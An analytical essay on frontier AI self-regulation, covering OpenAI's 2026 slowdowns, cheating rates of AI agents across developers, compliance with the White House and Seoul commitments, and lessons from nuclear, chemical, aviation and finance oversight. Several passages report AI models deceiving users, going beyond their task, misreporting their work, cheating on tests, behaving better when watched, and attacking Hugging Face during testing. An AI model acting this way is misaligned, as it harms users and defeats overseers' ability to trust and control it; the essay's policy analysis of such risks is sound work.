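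Governments also press developers directly. By mid-2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A request like this can change a release within days, probably much faster than a company could influence its peers by setting an example.

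In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Google then added lower thresholds in April so that it would respond to some risks earlier, and OpenAI tightened its research controls in August, citing the Hugging Face incident and evidence that Astra might be at its Critical level. If these companies had mainly been following Anthropic's lead, they should have loosened their standards instead. Anthropic's example probably did more to spread the form of the frameworks than to determine how strict other companies would be.

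### What OpenAI gave up on its own

OpenAI has since accepted substantial delays without any agreement that its competitors would do the same. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped many projects until staff could move them to more secure systems. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

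OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its models' activity. Detectors check every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. The 20 percent overhead applies only to the computing power that OpenAI monitors. If that were 30 percent of all the computing power it used to run models, the overhead on the total would be 6 percent.

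On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond a task without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

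A leading company can therefore cancel a finished model for safety reasons and remain a leader. But the cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. The company could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two to seven weeks after the planned launch of the cancelled version. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because of demand for Astra. A company that can't serve all its customers loses fewer sales by delaying a new product.

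The faults would also have bothered customers. Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program doesn't want it to change other files and mislead them about what it did. So the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would cancel a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

The August slowdown is better evidence of that, because its main purpose was to contain models that might attack outsiders. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face incident, and TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that didn't slow down. Both cases show that a company acting alone can bear a delay of some weeks, but they provide little evidence about a delay of many months.

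### How far apart developers remain

Similar frameworks have not produced similar models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker gave the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

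In 1,000 such runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat 628 times. Google's two models differ more from each other than Grok 4.7 does from any of the three best models. Pressing a company to improve its most prominent model may therefore do little for the rest of its products. A standard would have to cover every model with the relevant abilities.

These rates don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Detection is also imperfect. AISI used an AI monitor to read the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when it studied them for cheating. It treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. But such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 1 and 50 percent.

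Open-weight models limit what pressure on the leading companies can achieve. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

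If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all adopted an excellent filter tomorrow, some users could get similar general abilities from a model without it by about March. Amazon's release also shows that a company can have a safety framework and belong to the Frontier Model Forum and still publish a model's weights.

### Ways of pressing a competitor

A company can publish its safety methods without anyone else's agreement. On the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which contains early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Competitors can use the guidelines immediately, and journalists can ask those that haven't to explain why.

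Publishing safety research works best when a competitor wants to improve but doesn't know how. It is less useful when a competitor has neglected well-known weaknesses, such as those FAR.AI found in some leading models. Working code, test sets and small trained classifiers would help more than a paper because they also save the competitor money, though attackers could study them too.

Shared testing puts more pressure on a company, because the results show where its models do worse than a competitor's. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse than its own models were. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in a set designed to provoke invented answers. Each company had a reason to look for faults that the other might have missed. But they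 chose what to test and when to publish, and a company with poor safeguards could decline to take part. Government testers can apply the same tests to several developers and have no product to promote.

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main place for this work. It surveys its members' practices and helps them develop common ways to test models and safeguards. Developers can also use forums of this kind to disclose risks to each other privately. This helps companies that already want to cooperate, but xAI and the leading Chinese developers weren't among the members whose frameworks the Forum compared. The Forum also left open how much weight a company should give to its competitors' risks. That disagreement is central to the competitor clauses, and because the Forum depends on its members' consent, it will find it hard to settle the question if one of them objects.

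Public criticism can reach companies that won't join an industry group, but it doesn't always change their policies. OpenAI kept its clause about careless rivals after critics objected to it in April 2025. Criticism is more likely to work when it includes a measurement that the company can improve. Telling a company that its agents cheat in half of a set of tests gives its engineers a specific problem to fix, while accusing it of racing mostly leads to a press statement. Critics are also more credible if they don't sell a competing model, so a developer may do more good by paying for independent tests than by criticizing a rival itself.

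Employees have more direct influence because companies compete for a small number of researchers. In September 2026, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui reported. The security disclosures of that summer probably contributed to this too. Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but it also removes a concerned person from later decisions. Employee pressure also does little at a company whose researchers don't share the concern.

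Customers press hardest for safeguards that protect themselves, so they are more likely to reject an agent that cheats than one with weak safeguards against biological weapons. Large buyers, especially governments, could still require those safeguards in their contracts, and rivals without them would lose business.

OpenAI is now openly appealing to its peers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI has also promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". These appeals have more weight because OpenAI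 had recently delayed its own work, but an appeal alone gives a competitor no new reason to agree.

### Whether a company should press its peers

A company has reason to press its peers because much of the danger comes from them. If five developers each carry an independent 2 percent risk, one company that cuts its own risk to 0.4 percent lowers the total from 9.6 to 8.1 percent. Persuading one competitor to do the same lowers the total to 6.6 percent. The second improvement is as valuable as the first, and may require only some engineers' time and publishing a method the company already has.

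Pressing peers is also consistent with what companies say about their own standards. Google calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and considers some safeguards much less valuable unless they are widespread. A company that believes this but doesn't try to persuade others is accepting most of the risk it describes. A company that lowers its own requirements because its competitors are careless has a particular duty to try to change their behaviour first.

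One objection is that companies press for rules that suit themselves. A leader could propose a threshold just above its own latest model, which would slow its competitors as they caught up. It could also promote a test that its own methods pass. A company can profit from a rule that also prevents a pandemic, so a mixed motive doesn't make a safety rule wrong. But outsiders should check whether the proposal would restrict the company making it, and whether a competitor could comply without buying that company's products. OpenAI's proposal would be more persuasive if the first threshold applied to the next model OpenAI itself wanted to train.

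Standards could also hurt small rivals. If a standard costs $5 million a year to follow, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with $20 million spends 25 percent. The small company might close even if its models were harmless. CSIS notes that American bills often apply only above a high threshold of training computation, cost or revenue, which spares most small developers. A capability threshold would work better, because a cheap model can be dangerous. Large companies could also help pay for shared filters and testing.

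This objection is much weaker for a small developer whose model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer's size doesn't reduce the harm to victims. Subsidising its safeguards would be a reasonable response to its lack of money, but exempting it wouldn't.

Pressing peers can also damage trust. Developers are more willing to tell each other about a new jailbreak or an escaped agent if they don't expect competitors to use the information in advertising. A company that uses such disclosures to embarrass a rival may soon stop receiving them. Pressing peers also invites scrutiny of the company's own record. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry than it promises to take itself. It has explained its reasons, but a competitor can fairly ask why it should adopt those measures before Anthropic does.

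Security researchers who find a flaw usually report it to the company privately, give it a fixed time to make repairs, often 90 days, and then publish. AI developers could treat weaknesses in each other's safeguards the same way, with a much shorter deadline if people were already exploiting them. A competitor would have a fair chance to fix the problem but would know that the weakness would eventually become public.

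## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Frontier AI developers made two large sets of voluntary promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and outsiders have since checked both. Companies mostly kept the promises that took little effort and were publicly visible, but showed much less evidence of keeping those that took more effort or were hard to check.

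### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated images and audio.

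*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, which is only moderately good, since coin flips would agree on half. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

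The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or 4 questions out of 30.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better. Inflection's score is consistent with this. It was the only early signer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 37 percent, below the later group's average, while the other six early signers averaged 74 percent. One company is weak evidence, but being a large frontier developer may have mattered more than signing early.

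Security of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) passed two questions out of three. Some of the eleven had little to protect because they largely don't develop models. Others may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves. But each of the three questions had at least one company that passed it, so companies could disclose something useful.

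The next-lowest score was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these scores, because a reward works only if people know about it.

The highest score, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because companies that don't make models that generate images or sound automatically passed all four labelling questions. These automatic passes also raise a company's overall score. A company that passed 11 of 30 questions would score 37 percent, but if four of those passes were automatic, it passed only 7 of the 26 questions that applied to it, or 27 percent.

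### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments were more specific. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that defined when a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Details were due before a summit in France in early 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the twenty signers published:

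| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

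Some companies published in the week of the summit, so the deadline probably affected their timing. But many of the documents were incomplete. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the original sixteen signers had not fulfilled the whole pledge. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework. The group gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

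The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to EU officials.

### How graders rated the companies

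*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The study was done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They are low partly because the benchmark expects practices that other industries built up over decades, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop them. It is fairer to compare companies with what the AI industry already does. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

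The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Banks have long had such roles, and a developer could create them without new research. In risk analysis, the best provisions together would score only 39 percent. Companies may not yet know how to do this part well, since it includes stating how much risk is tolerable and choosing measurements that show when a model exceeds that level.

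The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades conduct more broadly. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from test results to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table sets these results beside the two earlier assessments:

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall index grade, July 2026 |
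|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top two in every column, though the graders measured different things. The order below them varies more. Meta narrowly beats Google for its written framework because it made more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models, but Google does better on the two broader assessments.

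The institute's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. It is debatable whether these changes broke the Seoul commitments. The signers promised to respect limits they would set themselves, so they are free to change those limits. But the pledge made no exception for companies whose competitors are careless, and OpenAI and Google have since added one to their frameworks.

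### Missed and disputed promises

The clearest breach was xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's tests and limits. The company's draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results, a promise that anyone could check.

xAI also weakened the framework itself. The February draft promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, while the final version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. The company also removed its specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack by then. They found no clear justification for the changes.

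Google released Gemini 2.5 in early 2025 before publishing safety information about it, saying it considered the first version experimental. This is a weak defence because people could already use the model.

The most serious allegations concern OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, says two employees emailed executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

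杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese account of the same report, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. But the two employees said executives had ignored repeated concerns about testing or acted on them very slowly.

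It isn't clear that OpenAI broke a written promise here. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and the company hadn't classified these models as Critical. The White House commitments did include "empowering trust and safety teams", and OpenAI failed to score on five questions, including the one about that commitment.

OpenAI had begun to respond before the New York Times published its report. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. Some former staff remained critical. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, wrote after resigning that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough caution (新京报, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*,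 2026). Robinson knew both what the framework required and how the company worked, but his account is one former employee's judgement.

### Why a good score can mislead

OpenAI had the highest score for its White House commitments. The emails could not have lowered that score, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks and news reports. The Future of Life Institute does use journalism, and its July 2026 index placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, but it had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

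OpenAI also passed both questions about rewarding people who report flaws, though passing does not show that a programme works well. In September 2026, according to 杨, a report that a security nonprofit submitted through OpenAI's reward programme went unanswered for a long time. The engineers responsible received it only after the researcher contacted people he knew at the company. The flaw could have exposed users' private chats on a compromised device.

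Relying on public evidence can also understate compliance. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence. For example, the Forum stated in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but it didn't identify the companies or the kinds of incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the members fully kept this commitment.

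The White House commitment to "protecting children" was vague enough to be easy to keep, and Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any constructive step. Meta passed because it works with two child-protection organisations, but a stricter grader could reasonably have failed it because encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Graders' choices can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance, and Anthropic led OpenAI by one percentage point. If the first two areas had counted for 30 percent each and the others for 20 percent each, OpenAI would have led by 32.6 to 32.1. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and disclosed that it had done so. Two of the Future of Life Institute's indicators give companies credit for answering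 its own survey and for endorsing a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on both.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the promises changed what companies did. All sixteen White House signers reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to advertise that anyway. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare signers with similar companies that hadn't signed, or compare the same companies' scores before and after signing. Wang and colleagues didn't have the data for either comparison. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments and haven't published frameworks, whereas twelve of the twenty signers have. But companies that were already willing to publish were probably also more willing to sign, and Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks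 before the summit.

### Which promises companies kept

Two promises in the Seoul pledge offer the best comparison, because the same companies made both. The first was to publish a framework by a fixed date, and 60 percent of the signers eventually published one. The second was to define how much risk would be intolerable, which left far more room for interpretation. All twelve companies that published a framework scored below 25 percent on the second promise, usually because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies therefore complied better with the promise that had specific wording and a deadline, although publishing a document is also much easier than setting a defensible limit on catastrophic risk.

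Cost and visibility probably explain much of the remaining difference. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, while protecting its weights is expensive and invisible to customers. A deadline can make a company finish a document, but is unlikely to make it pay for years of security work that nobody inspects.

Specific wording also makes a broken promise easier to prove. Outsiders could tell immediately that Grok 4 had no model card, but they still can't tell whether most companies protect their model weights properly. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report what they have done, perhaps after six months. This would take little work, and Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments.

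The evidence for outside checkers is weaker, because neither pledge created an official one. Unofficial graders found many of the failures, and public grades may have encouraged some improvement. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, whose reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework. But public embarrassment alone doesn't always work. Since 2025, Mistral has appeared on public lists of companies without a framework, and it still hasn't published one.

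An official checker would also need permission to examine more than whether a company followed its own procedures. G42 has promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer with that limit could confirm that a company has a channel for staff warnings without checking whether its executives act on them.

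## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Nuclear operators, chemical makers, airlines and stockbrokers have tried to police themselves, some for more than 40 years. Self-regulation has worked best where inspectors could see what each company did and a government agency could punish any company that ignored the inspectors. Frontier AI has only some of the conditions that made this possible.

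### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. It now has 22 members, whose dues cover most of its annual budget of about $110 million.

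The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, licenses nuclear reactors and checks whether plants obey federal rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) holds plants to higher standards that the industry helps to write. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other companies' plants, who watch people at work and see how control room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive.

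INPO's inspection reports are confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors. But the nuclear plants' shared insurer sees them, and the results affect what a company pays for insurance. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act gave operators a strong reason to watch each other, because it makes them all contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant.

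If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the company's chief executive and then with its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. If a plant breaks a federal rule and the company doesn't report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

Members also have to share what goes wrong, and they report the most urgent events within six working days of discovering them. INPO looks for patterns across the industry and turns the most important lessons into instructions that every member must follow. Inspectors later check whether the changes worked.

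At the end of 2024, the median American nuclear plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents were both near their lowest ever. But sudden reactor shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO acknowledges that it is struggling to halve the number of consequential events from the 2021 level.

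Researchers can't easily tell how much of the long improvement INPO caused, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earn more when their plants run without interruption. Reliability is an imperfect guide to the risk of a meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare to measure that risk directly. Suppose 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down each year. The chance of no meltdown in 45 years is then 64 percent. If the risk were ten times smaller, it would be 96 percent. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence for which risk is the true one.

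### Chemicals

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people polled didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

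Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it didn't require any particular results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

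King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size, and calculated

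relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They put the results on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next. This method avoids penalising a company for being large or for working in a dirty branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, as were large and well-known ones. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was about a tenth of the typical variation between companies, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time. They therefore hesitated to conclude that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but none of their tests found that it had helped.

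Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions. But after the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members, compared with about 2 for members. One explanation is that membership reassured the public and reduced the pressure on companies that joined.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and statistical methods designed to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants owned by non-members, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year.

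The association addressed the most obvious weakness in 2005 by making outside certification compulsory, but two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found that certification had no statistically significant effect on average. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined accidents at 1,136 facilities.

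Some plants may still have benefited, since these are averages. Andrew King was more optimistic about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a government report that says his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". The two later studies offer little evidence that it did. A likely reason is that an outside auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures even if those procedures don't require it to pollute less. The procedural audits that G42 and Anthropic promised have the same weakness.

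King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

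### Aviation

Aviation's voluntary programmes are mainly for learning from mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) describes how aviation staff can report incidents to a confidential database. In the United States, NASA has run the best-known one since 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, generally waives the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

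The FAA gives up some punishments in exchange for information it would otherwise not get. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway has good reason to keep quiet if they could lose their licence for reporting it. If the pilot reports it, the airport can fix any confusing lights before another crew makes the same mistake.

Joint safety teams use this kind of information to choose improvements for the whole industry. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, includes American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions. It aimed to cut the country's airline fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007 and reported a cut of 83 percent, according to the wiki article *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. The team's work doesn't account for all of that cut. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a long decline in accident rates that began decades earlier, and safer aircraft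 and better training would have reduced deaths in any case.

Comparisons between airlines have the same selection problem as the chemical studies. In 2025, airlines in IATA, the international airline association, had 0.72 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.32 for all airlines, according to Asian Aviation's *IATA*. IATA members must pass regular safety audits, which may help. But many are large, established airlines that would probably be safer than average even without IATA.

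Even in aviation, organisations count accidents differently:

| Organisation | Accidents in 2024 | Accidents in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Safety Foundation | About 140 | 101 | −28% |
| ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency | 95 | 85 | −11% |
| IATA | 54 | 51 | −6% |

The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) covers commercial airliners of all types, while ICAO counts only scheduled flights by aeroplanes above a certain weight. The Foundation, ICAO and IATA all found fewer accidents, but deaths rose. IATA recorded seven fatal accidents with 244 deaths on board in 2024, and eight with 394 deaths in 2025. Because a single crash can change the yearly death toll so much, airlines learn more from minor incidents, which are far more numerous.

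### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one that covers brokers generally. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can bar people from the industry. A brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, which makes expulsion a much more serious penalty than it is in an ordinary trade association.

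FINRA gets this power from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its punishments. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't expel a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. This supervision slows FINRA down, but it gives firms some protection against competitors who might use the rules to drive them out.

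Two large frauds, including one run by the financier Allen Stanford, exposed the limits of this system. FINRA reviewed its own performance in 2009 and found that it had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. It was slow to act, partly because staff doubted that the certificates his bank sold fell under their authority. The scheme, worth about $7 billion, continued until 2009.

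FINRA and its predecessor had also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. He ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that they had no authority to inspect. Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, which FINRA's predecessor then owned. The SEC had authority over investment advisers but also missed the fraud, despite repeated complaints.

The gap in FINRA's authority is especially relevant to AI because companies are planning an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. An inspector limited to released models would have had no reason to look at the internal tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

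### Which conditions hold for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. Based on these, they make five recommendations for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise without burdening them too much. But they chose two industries in which industry groups had already been key to improving safety. Their study is therefore better evidence of how self-regulation can succeed than of how often it does, and the chemical industry is an important counterexample.

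The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that such efforts are rare, partly because governments developed many of the most dangerous technologies themselves.

The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 analysis of a proposed American framework counts roughly five frontier AI developers, fewer than INPO's 22 members. With so few companies, each can keep track of the others, and any refusal to join is obvious. But nuclear operators could lend each other inspectors because they mostly weren't competing for the same customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's training systems could learn methods worth billions of dollars. An AI body would need inspectors who don't work for a competitor, and they would be harder to find because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Inspections every two years would also miss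 several generations of models.

Visible accidents pushed the nuclear and chemical industries to regulate themselves. AI has had visible incidents too, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but some of its worst failures, such as the theft of model weights or deception by a model, could stay hidden. An AI body would therefore have to collect reports of smaller failures, as INPO does with reactor shutdowns. Jailbreaks, escapes from test environments and attacks that monitors missed would be useful warnings.

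In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but gives no examples or figures. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It wants companies to report serious incidents to a government body and share near misses voluntarily.

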